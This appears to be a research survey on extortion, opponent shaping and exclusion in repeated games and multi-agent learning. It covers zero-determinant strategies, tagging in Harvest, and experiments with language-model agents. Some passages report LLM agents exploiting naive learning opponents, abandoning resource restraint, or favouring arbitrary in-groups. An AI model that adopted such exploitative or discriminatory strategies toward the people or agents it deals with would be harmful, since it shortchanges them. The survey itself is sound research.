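An agent can get less than mutual cooperation would give it and still do better than under mutual defection. The best-known case comes from Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Two players, X and Y, play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. Press and Dyson showed that X can choose these probabilities so that the average payoffs over a long match satisfy

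$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

whatever Y does. The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times Y's. Press and Dyson call strategies that enforce a linear relation of this kind zero-determinant strategies, because their proof works by making a determinant equal to zero.

The table gives one such strategy for χ = 3. Each probability starts from what X has just done, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. It then shifts by X's gain in that round minus three times Y's gain, divided by 26. (Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same ratio. A larger one makes X react more slowly.)

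| Last round (X, Y) | X's payoff minus P | Y's payoff minus P | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, give a short proof, without determinants, that a strategy can hold player X's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff at three times player Y's. After each round, the strategy sets the difference between X's next probability of cooperating and X's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) in proportion to X's gain minus three times Y's. Averaged over the possible outcomes of a round, this difference is the change in X's overall chance of cooperating from that round to the next. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, these changes must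 average out to zero over a long match, so X's average gain must be three times Y's.

Suppose Y always cooperates. X then moves from cooperation to defection with probability 4/26 and back again with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X gets 3 or 5, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y could also cooperate less:

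| Y's behaviour | Y's average payoff | X's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Never cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Y's defection lowers X's payoff more than its own, but it lowers both. Y always gets a quarter of the players' joint gain over mutual defection, so it does best by cooperating fully, which maximizes that gain. Y is exploited in the sense that it earns less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but it still earns more than the 1 it could secure by defecting. Because Y needs this incentive to cooperate, there is a limit to how much X can take. As χ grows, X's best payoff approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, leaving Y almost no reason to cooperate.

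This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because X could get 5 per round by always defecting against a player that always cooperates. An opponent that adapts would then stop cooperating, so extortion benefits X only if X holds its strategy fixed while Y learns. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, a Y that kept making small improvements to its own score always ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 for itself and 3.94 for X. They did not prove that this must happen, and Earnest (2013) found exceptions in *Extortion and Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A longer memory would not help Y, because against an opponent that remembers one round, every long-memory strategy is equivalent to some short-memory one.

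Y may still have a reason to resist if X might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. By defecting, Y gives up some payoff now in the hope that X will lower χ. Doing this has little point against a computer program that never changes, and people seem to act accordingly. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against such programs. In long games where the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

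### Learners that find extortion themselves

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra. Ten years later, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent that discovered extortion by trial and error. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on what the opponent learns. Earlier methods calculated the opponent's next learning step, which required access to its learning rule, and looked only a few steps ahead.

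Lu and colleagues instead treated a series of 100 episodes as one long game. The opponent is a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment and updates its policy after every episode. The other player, called the shaper, picks a new policy for each episode and is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole series. It can therefore gain by accepting a lower reward in an early episode if that makes the opponent more cooperative later.

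In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Two naive learners ended up close to mutual defection, scoring −1.98 each. Against the shaper, a naive learner averaged −2.14 and the shaper −0.51. The naive learner got less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting, which cannot happen to the victim of a zero-determinant extortioner. The shaper began by copying the opponent's last move, which taught the naive learner to cooperate. It then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection, and the naive learner adapted too slowly to keep up.

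The shaper also played against an opponent that sees the shaper's next policy and plays the best reply to it. The shaper averaged −0.71 against this opponent, and the two players' payoffs lay almost on a straight line, as in Press and Dyson's formula. An opponent that responds well can therefore limit the shaper to ordinary extortion, while a slow learner can lose more than it would under ordinary extortion.

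Shaping can also leave the opponent better off than it would be with another naive learner. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, tested a simpler method on three grid games. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was theirs. The shaper earned 4.63 per episode, and its opponent earned −3.35. Khan and colleagues regard this game as a poor test, because simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in it. In a grid version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the shaper earned 22.44 and its opponent 21.49, while two naive learners playing each other earned about 5.6 each. In a grid version of matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the shaper earned 0.14 and its opponent −0.14.

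The result in Cleanup is less clear-cut. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents, which observe many episodes in a row and so can see how a partner changes. They used a simplified two-player Cleanup in which agents could also temporarily freeze each other with a beam. Naive agents paired with learning-aware agents came to fire the beam less often and did much more of the cleaning than their partners. But they also earned more than naive agents paired with agents trained by rival methods.

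### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) applied the method to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each gave its move as a single letter. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in trials of five 20-round episodes. The opponent updated its parameters after every episode, using only the rewards from that episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, and its prompt included a running count of each combination of moves.

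| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average payoffs per round after training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected. Press and Dyson's extortion could not explain this result, because an extortioner can earn at most about 3.67 per round with these payoffs. As in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the opponent got much less than it could have guaranteed itself. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

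The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain its advantage. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar count, which restarted with each episode, and both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma still ended up with a payoff of 1.

In this version of Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If they collide, each gets −5. Without a shaper, every run settled into one of the two unequal equilibria, but neither player won consistently, so the average was 2. The shaper always reached the equilibrium that favoured it.

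The result in Chicken should be more stable than the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the losing player cannot gain by changing its strategy alone, so the outcome should last even if both players keep learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loser could get ten times as much by always defecting, so the exploitation lasts only until the loser learns to do so. The payoffs were measured after training had stopped, so they do not show how long this would take. The experiments also used only one small model and games with only two moves. The players could not talk to each other, and communication might make shaping either easier or harder.

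In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, most pairs of naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium, while pairs with a shaper, an agent that steers its partner's learning, consistently reached the better one. Shaping thus helped both players when their interests matched but harmed one of them when they did not.

### Whether extortion survives in a population

In a population where successful strategies spread, a successful extortioner increasingly meets other extortioners. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that an extortioner never cooperates after a round of mutual defection. Two extortioners therefore end up defecting against each other forever, and each earns 1 per round. Among extortioners with χ = 3, a player that always cooperates earns 1.91, so it will spread,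 which means that extortion is not evolutionarily stable.

Adami and Hintze also studied a related strategy that holds its opponent's average payoff at 2, whatever the opponent does. They matched it against win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. The controlling strategy wins every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 against each other, while controlling players hold each other to 2. The controlling players always died out in calculations where they started as anywhere from 10% to 90% of the population.

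A tournament among 204 strategies gave a similar result. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that an extortioner with χ = 2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th by total score, with 1.82 points per round. The top strategy won 23% of its matches and scored 2.94 points per round. It and the other leading strategies behaved like extortioners toward weak opponents but cooperated with strong ones.

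Adami and Hintze considered a version of the controlling strategy that uses a tag to recognize players using the same strategy and cooperates with them, which removes the main weakness of extortion. Against players that always defect, this version takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because other strategies can evolve to imitate the tag.

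Population size also matters, because players don't play against themselves. In an example from Hilbe and colleagues, two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 2 each when they meet. When an extortioner meets a win-stay-lose-shift player, the extortioner gets 1.13 and the other player gets 0.01. Two extortioners get nothing from each other. In a very large population with 40% win-stay-lose-shift players, those players average 0.81 and extortioners average 0.45. In a population of five, with two win-stay-lose-shift players and three extortioners, only one of each win-stay-lose-shift player's four partners uses the same strategy. Win-stay-lose-shift players then average 0.51, and extortioners average 0.57. A population of two is the case that Press and Dyson analysed.

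In larger populations, extortion can even help cooperation begin. Extortioners and players that always defect earn the same against each other, so extortioners can become common by chance. Win-stay-lose-shift can then spread, because it earns a little from extortioners and a lot from its own kind. The most successful strategies in large populations are often generous. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes strategies that forgive defection and replace extortioners in these populations. Hilbe and colleagues explain that generous strategies follow a relation like Press and Dyson's, but with the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, in place of the payoff for mutual defection, P. A generous player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection.

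Extortion can last when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). Everyone started out cooperating. When both populations evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting and neither extorted the other. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they gained at first by defecting, but the hosts then evolved extortion and forced them to cooperate. In the end, the hosts' gain over mutual defection was more than ten times the symbionts' gain.

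The hosts have to adapt slowly because, once the symbionts cooperate, a host would do even better by always defecting. If hosts adapted quickly, they would switch to defection, and the symbionts would stop cooperating. Similarly, the smaller group in the demand game gets less because it adapts faster. Opponent shaping has the same asymmetry in speed. In the experiments with language models, the opponent updated five times for every update of the shaper.

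### When two learning-aware agents cooperate

If both agents try to shape each other, neither has a naive learner to exploit. Lu and colleagues found that two of their shapers could reach cooperation, scoring −1.01 each, but they first trained the shapers against only naive learners and then gradually replaced those opponents with other shapers.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained against naive ones learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortionate agents then continued learning against each other, both became cooperative, because each at least slightly rewarded the other's cooperation.

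The effect also appeared without a fixed order of training. In a mixed pool, learning-aware agents moved away from defection and toward extortion when they played naive learners, and from extortion toward cooperation when they played one another. They ended up cooperating with one another, and always defecting was no longer an equilibrium. When the pool contained only learning-aware agents, they remained stuck in mutual defection. None of them changed its policy between episodes as a naive learner does, so none could learn that its behaviour might make a partner more cooperative.

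LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), an older method, shows the same two influences. A LOLA agent predicts how its opponent will change over the coming learning steps and adjusts its own policy accordingly. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they looked only a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. Over a few steps, the predicted opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself an extortioner, but over many steps it comes to resemble a naive learner that will give in.

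In a version of the experiment with neural networks, the learning-aware agents were not told whether their partner was learning-aware or naive and had to infer it from the partner's play. They cooperated with other learning-aware agents but extorted naive learners. The presence of naive learners in training had made that cooperation possible.

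## Exclusion from a shared resource

Unlike an extortioner, which needs a partner that keeps cooperating, an agent in Harvest can gain without any cooperation by firing its beam at rivals so that they cannot pick apples for a while. When Perolat and colleagues trained ordinary learners on this game in 2017, the orchard collapsed and then recovered because agents removed one another with the beam.

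### Plenty, collapse and recovery

In the main experiment, twelve agents share a large open map, and each learns only from the apples it picks itself. A hit with the beam is called a tag, and the shooter loses only the time spent aiming. At first the agents act entirely at random, but the share of random actions slowly falls to one in ten.

For about 900 episodes, apples stay plentiful. The agents wander and pick whatever they come across, which leaves enough apples for regrowth, and the group's total return is already close to its peak. The agents gradually learn to head for denser patches and to stop tagging, because removing a rival gains them nothing while apples are everywhere.

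The agents then become so good at picking that, from about episode 900, they strip the orchard in every episode. At the worst point of the collapse, the last apple is gone after roughly 500 steps, and the agents collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random.

The recovery starts around episode 1,500. Tagging returns first where apples are scarce, because removing a rival from the game leaves apples for the shooter. The agents then learn to tag at increasing levels of abundance. Peace, the average number of agents in play, keeps falling, while efficiency and sustainability rise to slightly above their original levels.

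Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at any moment. Each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, so 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode would keep an average of four of the twelve agents away. The remaining eight can pick freely with less risk of exhausting a patch, so this explanation doesn't require any agent to learn restraint.

The explanation fits two other results. When Perolat and colleagues switched off the beam, agents late in training still often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) varied the number of agents in a similar game. A single agent did best, groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, and larger groups stripped it. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the regrowth lost when it picks an apple.

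In October 2026, Wu and Silva trained ten independent Q-learners on Harvest as a baseline for a study of reputation, and reproduced the collapse but not the recovery. The average return peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, while the average time at which agents collected apples fell from about step 480 to step 260. The agents could tag one another, and training ran past 5,000 episodes, but Wu and Silva report no later upturn, so the ability to tag does not guarantee recovery. Their agents saw only five squares in each direction, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents saw twenty squares ahead. A shorter view makes it harder to aim at rivals or guard a patch, which may explain the lack of recovery, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

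### A territory for one agent

An agent that has an orchard to itself learns to harvest with restraint. Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent in a group would learn to use its tagging beam to create such a private area. They let only one of twelve agents tag and repeated the experiment with different random seeds.

The armed agent took over a small part of the map, tagged agents that came near, and kept its patch productive. The other eleven agents ranged over the rest of the map and generally stripped it of apples. The armed agent collected more apples per episode than they did.

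The armed agent's reward and discount factor did not make it more patient than the others, but unarmed agents that held back would only have left more apples for other agents.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, teams made up entirely of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for apples to regrow, and their orchards lasted much longer than those of other models. From the third of five trials on, however, nearly all of these agents had concluded in their notes that waiting didn't pay because others stripped the patches anyway. When Claude shared an orchard with four other models, it soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and noted that "apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed team exhausted the orchard as fast as teams without Claude.

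People also divide shared resources this way. Perolat and colleagues cite territories in lobster fisheries, including Maine's, and laboratory experiments in which people playing a similar video game split the resource into separate areas.

### Equal abilities on unequal ground

The armed agent held its territory because the experimenters had given it an advantage. Perolat and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which all twelve agents could tag and only the map varied. The four maps differed in how easily an agent could keep others out of a region. In each run, they identified the agent with the highest return over the first 1,000 episodes and checked whether it stayed ahead.

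| Map | Layout | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | Walled regions with one way in | Temporary |
| Single entrance, one richer region | Same walls, but apples stand closer together in one corner and so regrow faster | Lasting |
| Several entrances | Two more ways into each region | None |
| No walls | Open ground | None |

Inequality was greater on maps where agents could more easily exclude others. An agent guarding a region with a single entrance only had to watch that entrance, and its beam was five squares wide. The first agent to learn to guard such a region could take most of the apples for a long time.

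On the map with equally rich regions, the other agents eventually caught up, probably because they could learn to hold regions that were just as good. They never caught up on the map with one richer corner, where the outcome is stable in the sense that the same agent stays ahead. The experimenters chose that agent using early episodes alone, and luck in those episodes would not have kept it ahead later, so the way they chose it does not explain its lead.

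The experiments differ in how much of the inequality the designers built in. In the collapse and recovery on the open map, every agent had the same abilities and no region had walls. The territory in the one-tagger run required that only one agent have the beam, and the lasting lead required both walls and a richer region. The designers did not decide which agent would come out ahead on the four maps. Other researchers now build in unequal power on purpose. One version of Harvest used by Demir and colleagues gives five of its ten agents a wider beam.

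"Lasting" also refers to a fairly short period. The longest-trained policy that Perolat and colleagues describe had trained for 3,900 episodes, or about 4 million steps, while Leibo and colleagues trained their agents in Gathering for 40 million steps. The commons experiments also kept the same agents, so they do not test whether a territory would survive the arrival of newcomers, as the pecking orders in Rachum and colleagues' experiments did.

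### Why every agent ends up tagging

Perolat and colleagues' Schelling diagrams compare policies that tag with policies that do not, and show why the population does not stop at a moderate amount of tagging.

With policies from episode 500, an agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone's return. Apples were still plentiful, but the switch left one more agent free to pick them without interruption. By episode 3,000, tagging gave an agent a higher return than not tagging, whatever the mix of taggers and non-taggers. All agents therefore tagged at equilibrium, although the average return was highest with seven non-taggers.

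Each of those seven could earn more by tagging, but the agents that already tag would then earn less. In the late diagram, once more than five agents do not tag, each additional agent that stops tagging raises the taggers' returns and lowers those of the other non-taggers. The taggers then face one fewer rival that shoots back. The non-taggers probably lose because the new non-tagger competes with them for the apples outside the taggers' reach.

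In the mixture with the highest average return, then, a minority of agents tags the rest and earns more than they do. Someone who wanted only to maximize the total number of apples would choose this mixture over both the equilibrium and a population in which nobody tags.

The diagram leaves out a further alternative, an orchard that all agents harvest with restraint.

### Whether the excluded would do better in an open commons

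Whether tagged agents lose from exclusion depends on what would happen without it. They do much worse than they would if all agents showed restraint. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that in a two-agent version of Harvest, each agent earned about 0.3 per step when both left each other alone and sometimes waited for apples to regrow, but only about 0.06 when both tagged and picked everything.

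An ungoverned commons, where nobody tags and everyone picks as fast as possible, is a much lower baseline. The late Schelling diagram suggests that agents without the beam would be worse off there than among some taggers. Beyond five non-taggers, their average return falls with each further agent that gives up tagging, until nobody tags. The one-tagger run also supports this. The tagger kept the others out of its patch, but they stripped the ground they controlled and would probably have stripped the patch too.

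So an excluded agent can get less than an equal share of a well-managed orchard and still get more than it would in an open one. The taggers exploit the agents they remove if the baseline is an equal share, but they may not if the baseline is what those agents would get in an open orchard.

The second comparison is weak evidence because it averages over all non-taggers, and an agent that is hit repeatedly may do worse than the average. It also comes from the map without walls. When one agent holds the richest region for thousands of episodes, the agents outside get none of the apples it protects, so they may lose more from its monopoly than they gain from that protection.

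### Removing agents with a bad reputation

Taggers in these experiments fire at whoever is in the way. Wu and Silva's main experiment gave agents a reason to aim at those who overharvest. Each agent keeps an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and updates it by fixed rules:

- An agent seen eating one of the last two apples in view gets a bad mark, and one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it gets a good mark.
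- If an observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view gets a bad mark.
- An agent seen firing at a target in good standing gets a bad mark. Firing at a target in bad standing costs no reputation.

Every agent's reward at each step is its apples plus its own reputation, so a perfect reputation is worth one apple per step. Each agent sees the others in yellow or red, depending on its opinion of them. The experimenters varied how widely agents share these opinions.

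In all versions with reputation, the average return rose above 110 apples, compared with about 50 without it. Returns and sustainability were highest when every agent's opinions reached the whole population. But that version also had the lowest equality, and its agents aimed their beams most consistently at those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that all the other agents may then repeatedly remove an agent with a bad reputation, leaving it little chance to restore its reputation. When agents shared opinions only with others within five squares, most of the gain in sustainability remained and equality stayed about as high as without sharing.

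Under the second rule, an agent that walks into a patch that others have stripped loses reputation with every observer that sees no apples. If the suggested explanation is right, the agent could be shut out even though it did not strip the patch.

### Choosing partners by their conduct

An agent can also exclude others by refusing to interact with them. If it chooses partners based on their past behavior, this can make cooperation more rewarding. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove that partner selection promotes cooperation under simple selection rules. Their result holds for agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. Selection works by changing which opponents each kind of agent meets.

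The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates this. Let $q_C$ be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and $q_D$ the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns $3q_C$ on average, while a defector earns $4q_D + (1 - q_D) = 1 + 3q_D$. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$q_C - q_D > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If partners meet at random, the two chances are equal and defection always earns 1 more. But when enough agents avoid known defectors, the difference between the two chances can exceed one third, which gives an agent that learns from its own reward a reason to cooperate.

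All this depends on agents being able to tell how a candidate behaves. When behavior is hard to observe, a learner may rely on something easier to observe instead.

### Choosing partners by a visible trait

Statistical discrimination means judging candidates by a visible trait that correlates with their usefulness, rather than by the usefulness itself. A hypothetical example shows why a learner might do this. Suppose 80% of red candidates cooperate and 40% of blue ones do, and an agent always chooses between one of each. If it always picks red, it gets a cooperator 80% of the time. If it studies both candidates and picks a cooperator whenever there is one, it succeeds 88% of the time, since both are defectors in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases. Studying them improves its result by only 8 percentage points, so if learning how takes any effort, the agent may never do so. Under the colour rule, however,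 nobody ever chooses the blue cooperators.

The temptation grows with the bias in the population:

| Red candidates that cooperate | Blue candidates that cooperate | Success when always picking red | Success when studying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 20% | 95% | 96% |

Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2021. They trained agents with several network designs on a social dilemma in which agents choose their partners. Candidates had easily visible features that correlated with their suitability as partners, and other features that determined the outcome. The experimenters varied how strongly the two kinds of features were correlated in the training population.

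All the agents discriminated substantially, relying on the visible correlate instead of the features that mattered. They discriminated less when the training population was less biased, as the example would suggest. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, also discriminated less, plausibly because they could judge a candidate by its behavior over time rather than only by what they saw at that moment. But even these agents showed substantial bias after training in a biased population.

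This kind of exclusion requires neither a beam nor hostility, because the chooser only follows its own reward. The excluded agents cannot easily correct it, because a blue cooperator that is never chosen has no chance to show that it cooperates.

In a follow-up, *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duenez-Guzman, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) describe partner choice as a demanding task in which an agent must attend to relevant information and ignore what merely stands out. They found that changing what agents perceive can reduce the discrimination. This fits the earlier result for recurrent networks, since both changes make relevant information easier to use.

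### Language models and arbitrary groups

The discriminating agents of 2021 had learned a real correlation in their training population, but later work shows that language models can develop a bias without one. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models still came to assign different groups to different tasks. Their allocations were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models sorted the groups more.

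Social scientists explain such biases by the trade-off between trying new options and repeating what has worked. Suppose members of two groups both succeed at a task 90% of the time. A chooser tries one member of each group, then always picks from the group with the better record. With probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, one member succeeds and the other fails. The group whose member failed then has a recorded success rate of zero, and the other group's rate can never fall that low, so a chooser who keeps to this rule never tries the first group again, even though both groups are equally good.

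Preferences among equally able candidates can also come from the models themselves. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) asked language-model agents to choose partners described by their personalities and told them all the candidates were equally capable. Agents with no assigned personality mostly chose conscientious partners. Agents with an assigned personality chose partners like themselves less often than chance, so a preference for similar partners does not explain the pattern.

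A prejudice held by only some agents can affect a whole population, as Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their simulated agents exchange opinions and come to trust those they agree with. Each agent also carries one of two labels that have nothing to do with the issues. Without prejudice, the population split into two camps unrelated to the labels. The researchers then made a fraction of the agents perceive more agreement with their own group and less with the other. Depending on the strength and prevalence of this bias, trust came to follow the labels. Under a very strong bias, this happened regardless of the agents' opinions. The researchers built the prejudice in, so the model shows how it spreads through a population but not how agents would learn it.

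In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether an agent relies on a candidate's group or the candidate's own record when the two conflict. Language-model agents with arbitrary group labels first saw a ten-round history in which members shared points. Each agent then had ten points to keep or give to two candidates, one from each group. In one history, both groups consistently favoured their own members. In another, they did too, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent, while the outsider had been generous. The table gives the insider's points minus the outsider's for four of the eighteen models.

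| Model | Groups favour their own | Same, but insider stingy and outsider generous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −8.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −4.02 |

Of the fifteen OpenAI models, the eleven stronger ones favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. The agents could not see the group labels when choosing, though they knew the candidates' groups from the history. When Chen displayed the labels, GPT-4.1 and some other mid-sized models moved back to slightly favouring the insider.

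Stronger models thus make better use of an individual's record, while Wu and colleagues found that newer and larger models sort groups more. Both findings can hold, despite their apparent conflict, if stronger models learn more from any record, including a group's. In Chen's experiments, most models also extended the favouritism they had observed to strangers with the same labels, though the smallest model hardly did so. A capable agent may therefore judge outsiders it knows on their merits and still exclude those it has never dealt with.

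The agents' behaviour depended more on the pattern they observed than on the label. Favouritism fell to near zero in all the models when the history showed everyone sharing equally. When it showed members of the agent's own group favouring the other side, the agents also favoured the other side. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in almost every live game, where its own even opening moves set the example for the rest. But it favoured its own group by 5.6 points when given a scripted history of groups favouring their own.

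## Agents made averse to inequality

Most of the agents described so far learn only from their own rewards, and taking too much doesn't reduce those rewards until the resource runs out. One remedy is to reduce an agent's reward whenever it has less or more than the others. Hughes and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a formula from behavioural economics. Later work has extended the idea and found conditions in which it makes things worse.

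### Envy and guilt as terms in a reward

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the formula in 1999. For agent *i* in a group of N agents with payoffs $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, the utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

The first sum measures how far agent *i* is behind agents that have more, and the second how far it is ahead of agents that have less. Hughes and colleagues call the two penalties envy and guilt as a shorthand. Fehr and Schmidt expected the envy weight α to exceed the guilt weight β in most people. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results for learning agents with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

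Suppose five agents play Cleanup. Three stay in the orchard and collect 10 apples each, while two clean the river and collect none. A harvester is 10 ahead of two agents, and a cleaner is 10 behind three:

$$U_{\text{harvester}} = 10 - \tfrac{0.05}{4}\times 20 = 9.75, \qquad U_{\text{cleaner}} = 0 - \tfrac{5}{4}\times 30 = -37.5$$

Each of the five agents would have a utility of 6 if they shared the 30 apples equally, and 0 if nobody cleaned and no apples grew. With these weights, a cleaner that gets no apples is better off when none grow than when the orchard feeds three others.

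The guilt term hardly affects the harvester. Giving one apple to a cleaner would lower its reward by 1 and its guilt penalty by less than 0.04. Such a small weight would change almost nothing in a single round, but it matters more in a long game, where the penalty for the same apple recurs at many steps.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a grid game, agents pick apples at different moments. If the formula used only the rewards of the current step, an agent that had just picked an apple would be ahead of everyone, and one step later it might be behind, even if all of them ate equally well over the episode. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade. Each agent *j* has a trace, updated at every step:

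$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. An agent's reward at each step is what it earned from the game, minus the envy and guilt penalties calculated from the traces.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a trace keeps 89.1% of its value from one step to the next. Suppose two agents take turns, each picking an apple every other step. Without traces, their rewards would differ by a whole apple at every step. With traces, their totals settle near 4.9 and 4.3, a small gap relative to either total.

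An apple contributes 1 to the agent's trace when the agent picks it, 0.891 one step later, and 0.794 the step after that. Summed over all steps, its contributions come to about 9.2. With a guilt weight of 0.05, the total penalty can therefore be almost half the value of the apple if the other agents have nothing. The penalty would be larger if old rewards faded more slowly.

### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

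The guilt penalty helped most in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest. In Cleanup, ordinary learners failed to provide enough clean water. When all five agents were guilty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped a little, but envy helped much more, even when only one of the five was envious.

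Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can do about its penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its lead by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on which apples are nearby, so guilt is a noisy signal of overharvesting.

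Envy affects behavior in Harvest by giving agents a reason to fire the beam, which takes 1 reward from the shooter and 50 from the target. Suppose an envious agent with a trace of 0 plays against one rival with a trace of 3. With α = 5, the envious agent loses 15 at every step. Hitting the rival once lowers the rival's trace to about −47, which removes the penalty until the rival catches up again. The envious agent therefore loses 1 instead of 15 on the step when it fires. Agents that overharvest near an envious agent lose far more from the beam than they gain from the apples, so they learn to pick less.

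When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Selfish behaviour in both games brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, which makes the damage hard to learn from. Inequity aversion therefore helps partly because its immediate penalty makes the consequences of an action easier to learn.

A short calculation in their appendix suggests why one envious agent can be enough while guilt needs many. Let a share *x* of a large group cooperate, and let cooperating pay *c* in the short term and defecting pay *d*, which is larger. The average payoff is then $d - (d-c)x$, so a defector is ahead of the average by $(d-c)x$. If guilt takes away *g* times this lead, cooperating pays better than defecting when

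$$g\,x > 1$$

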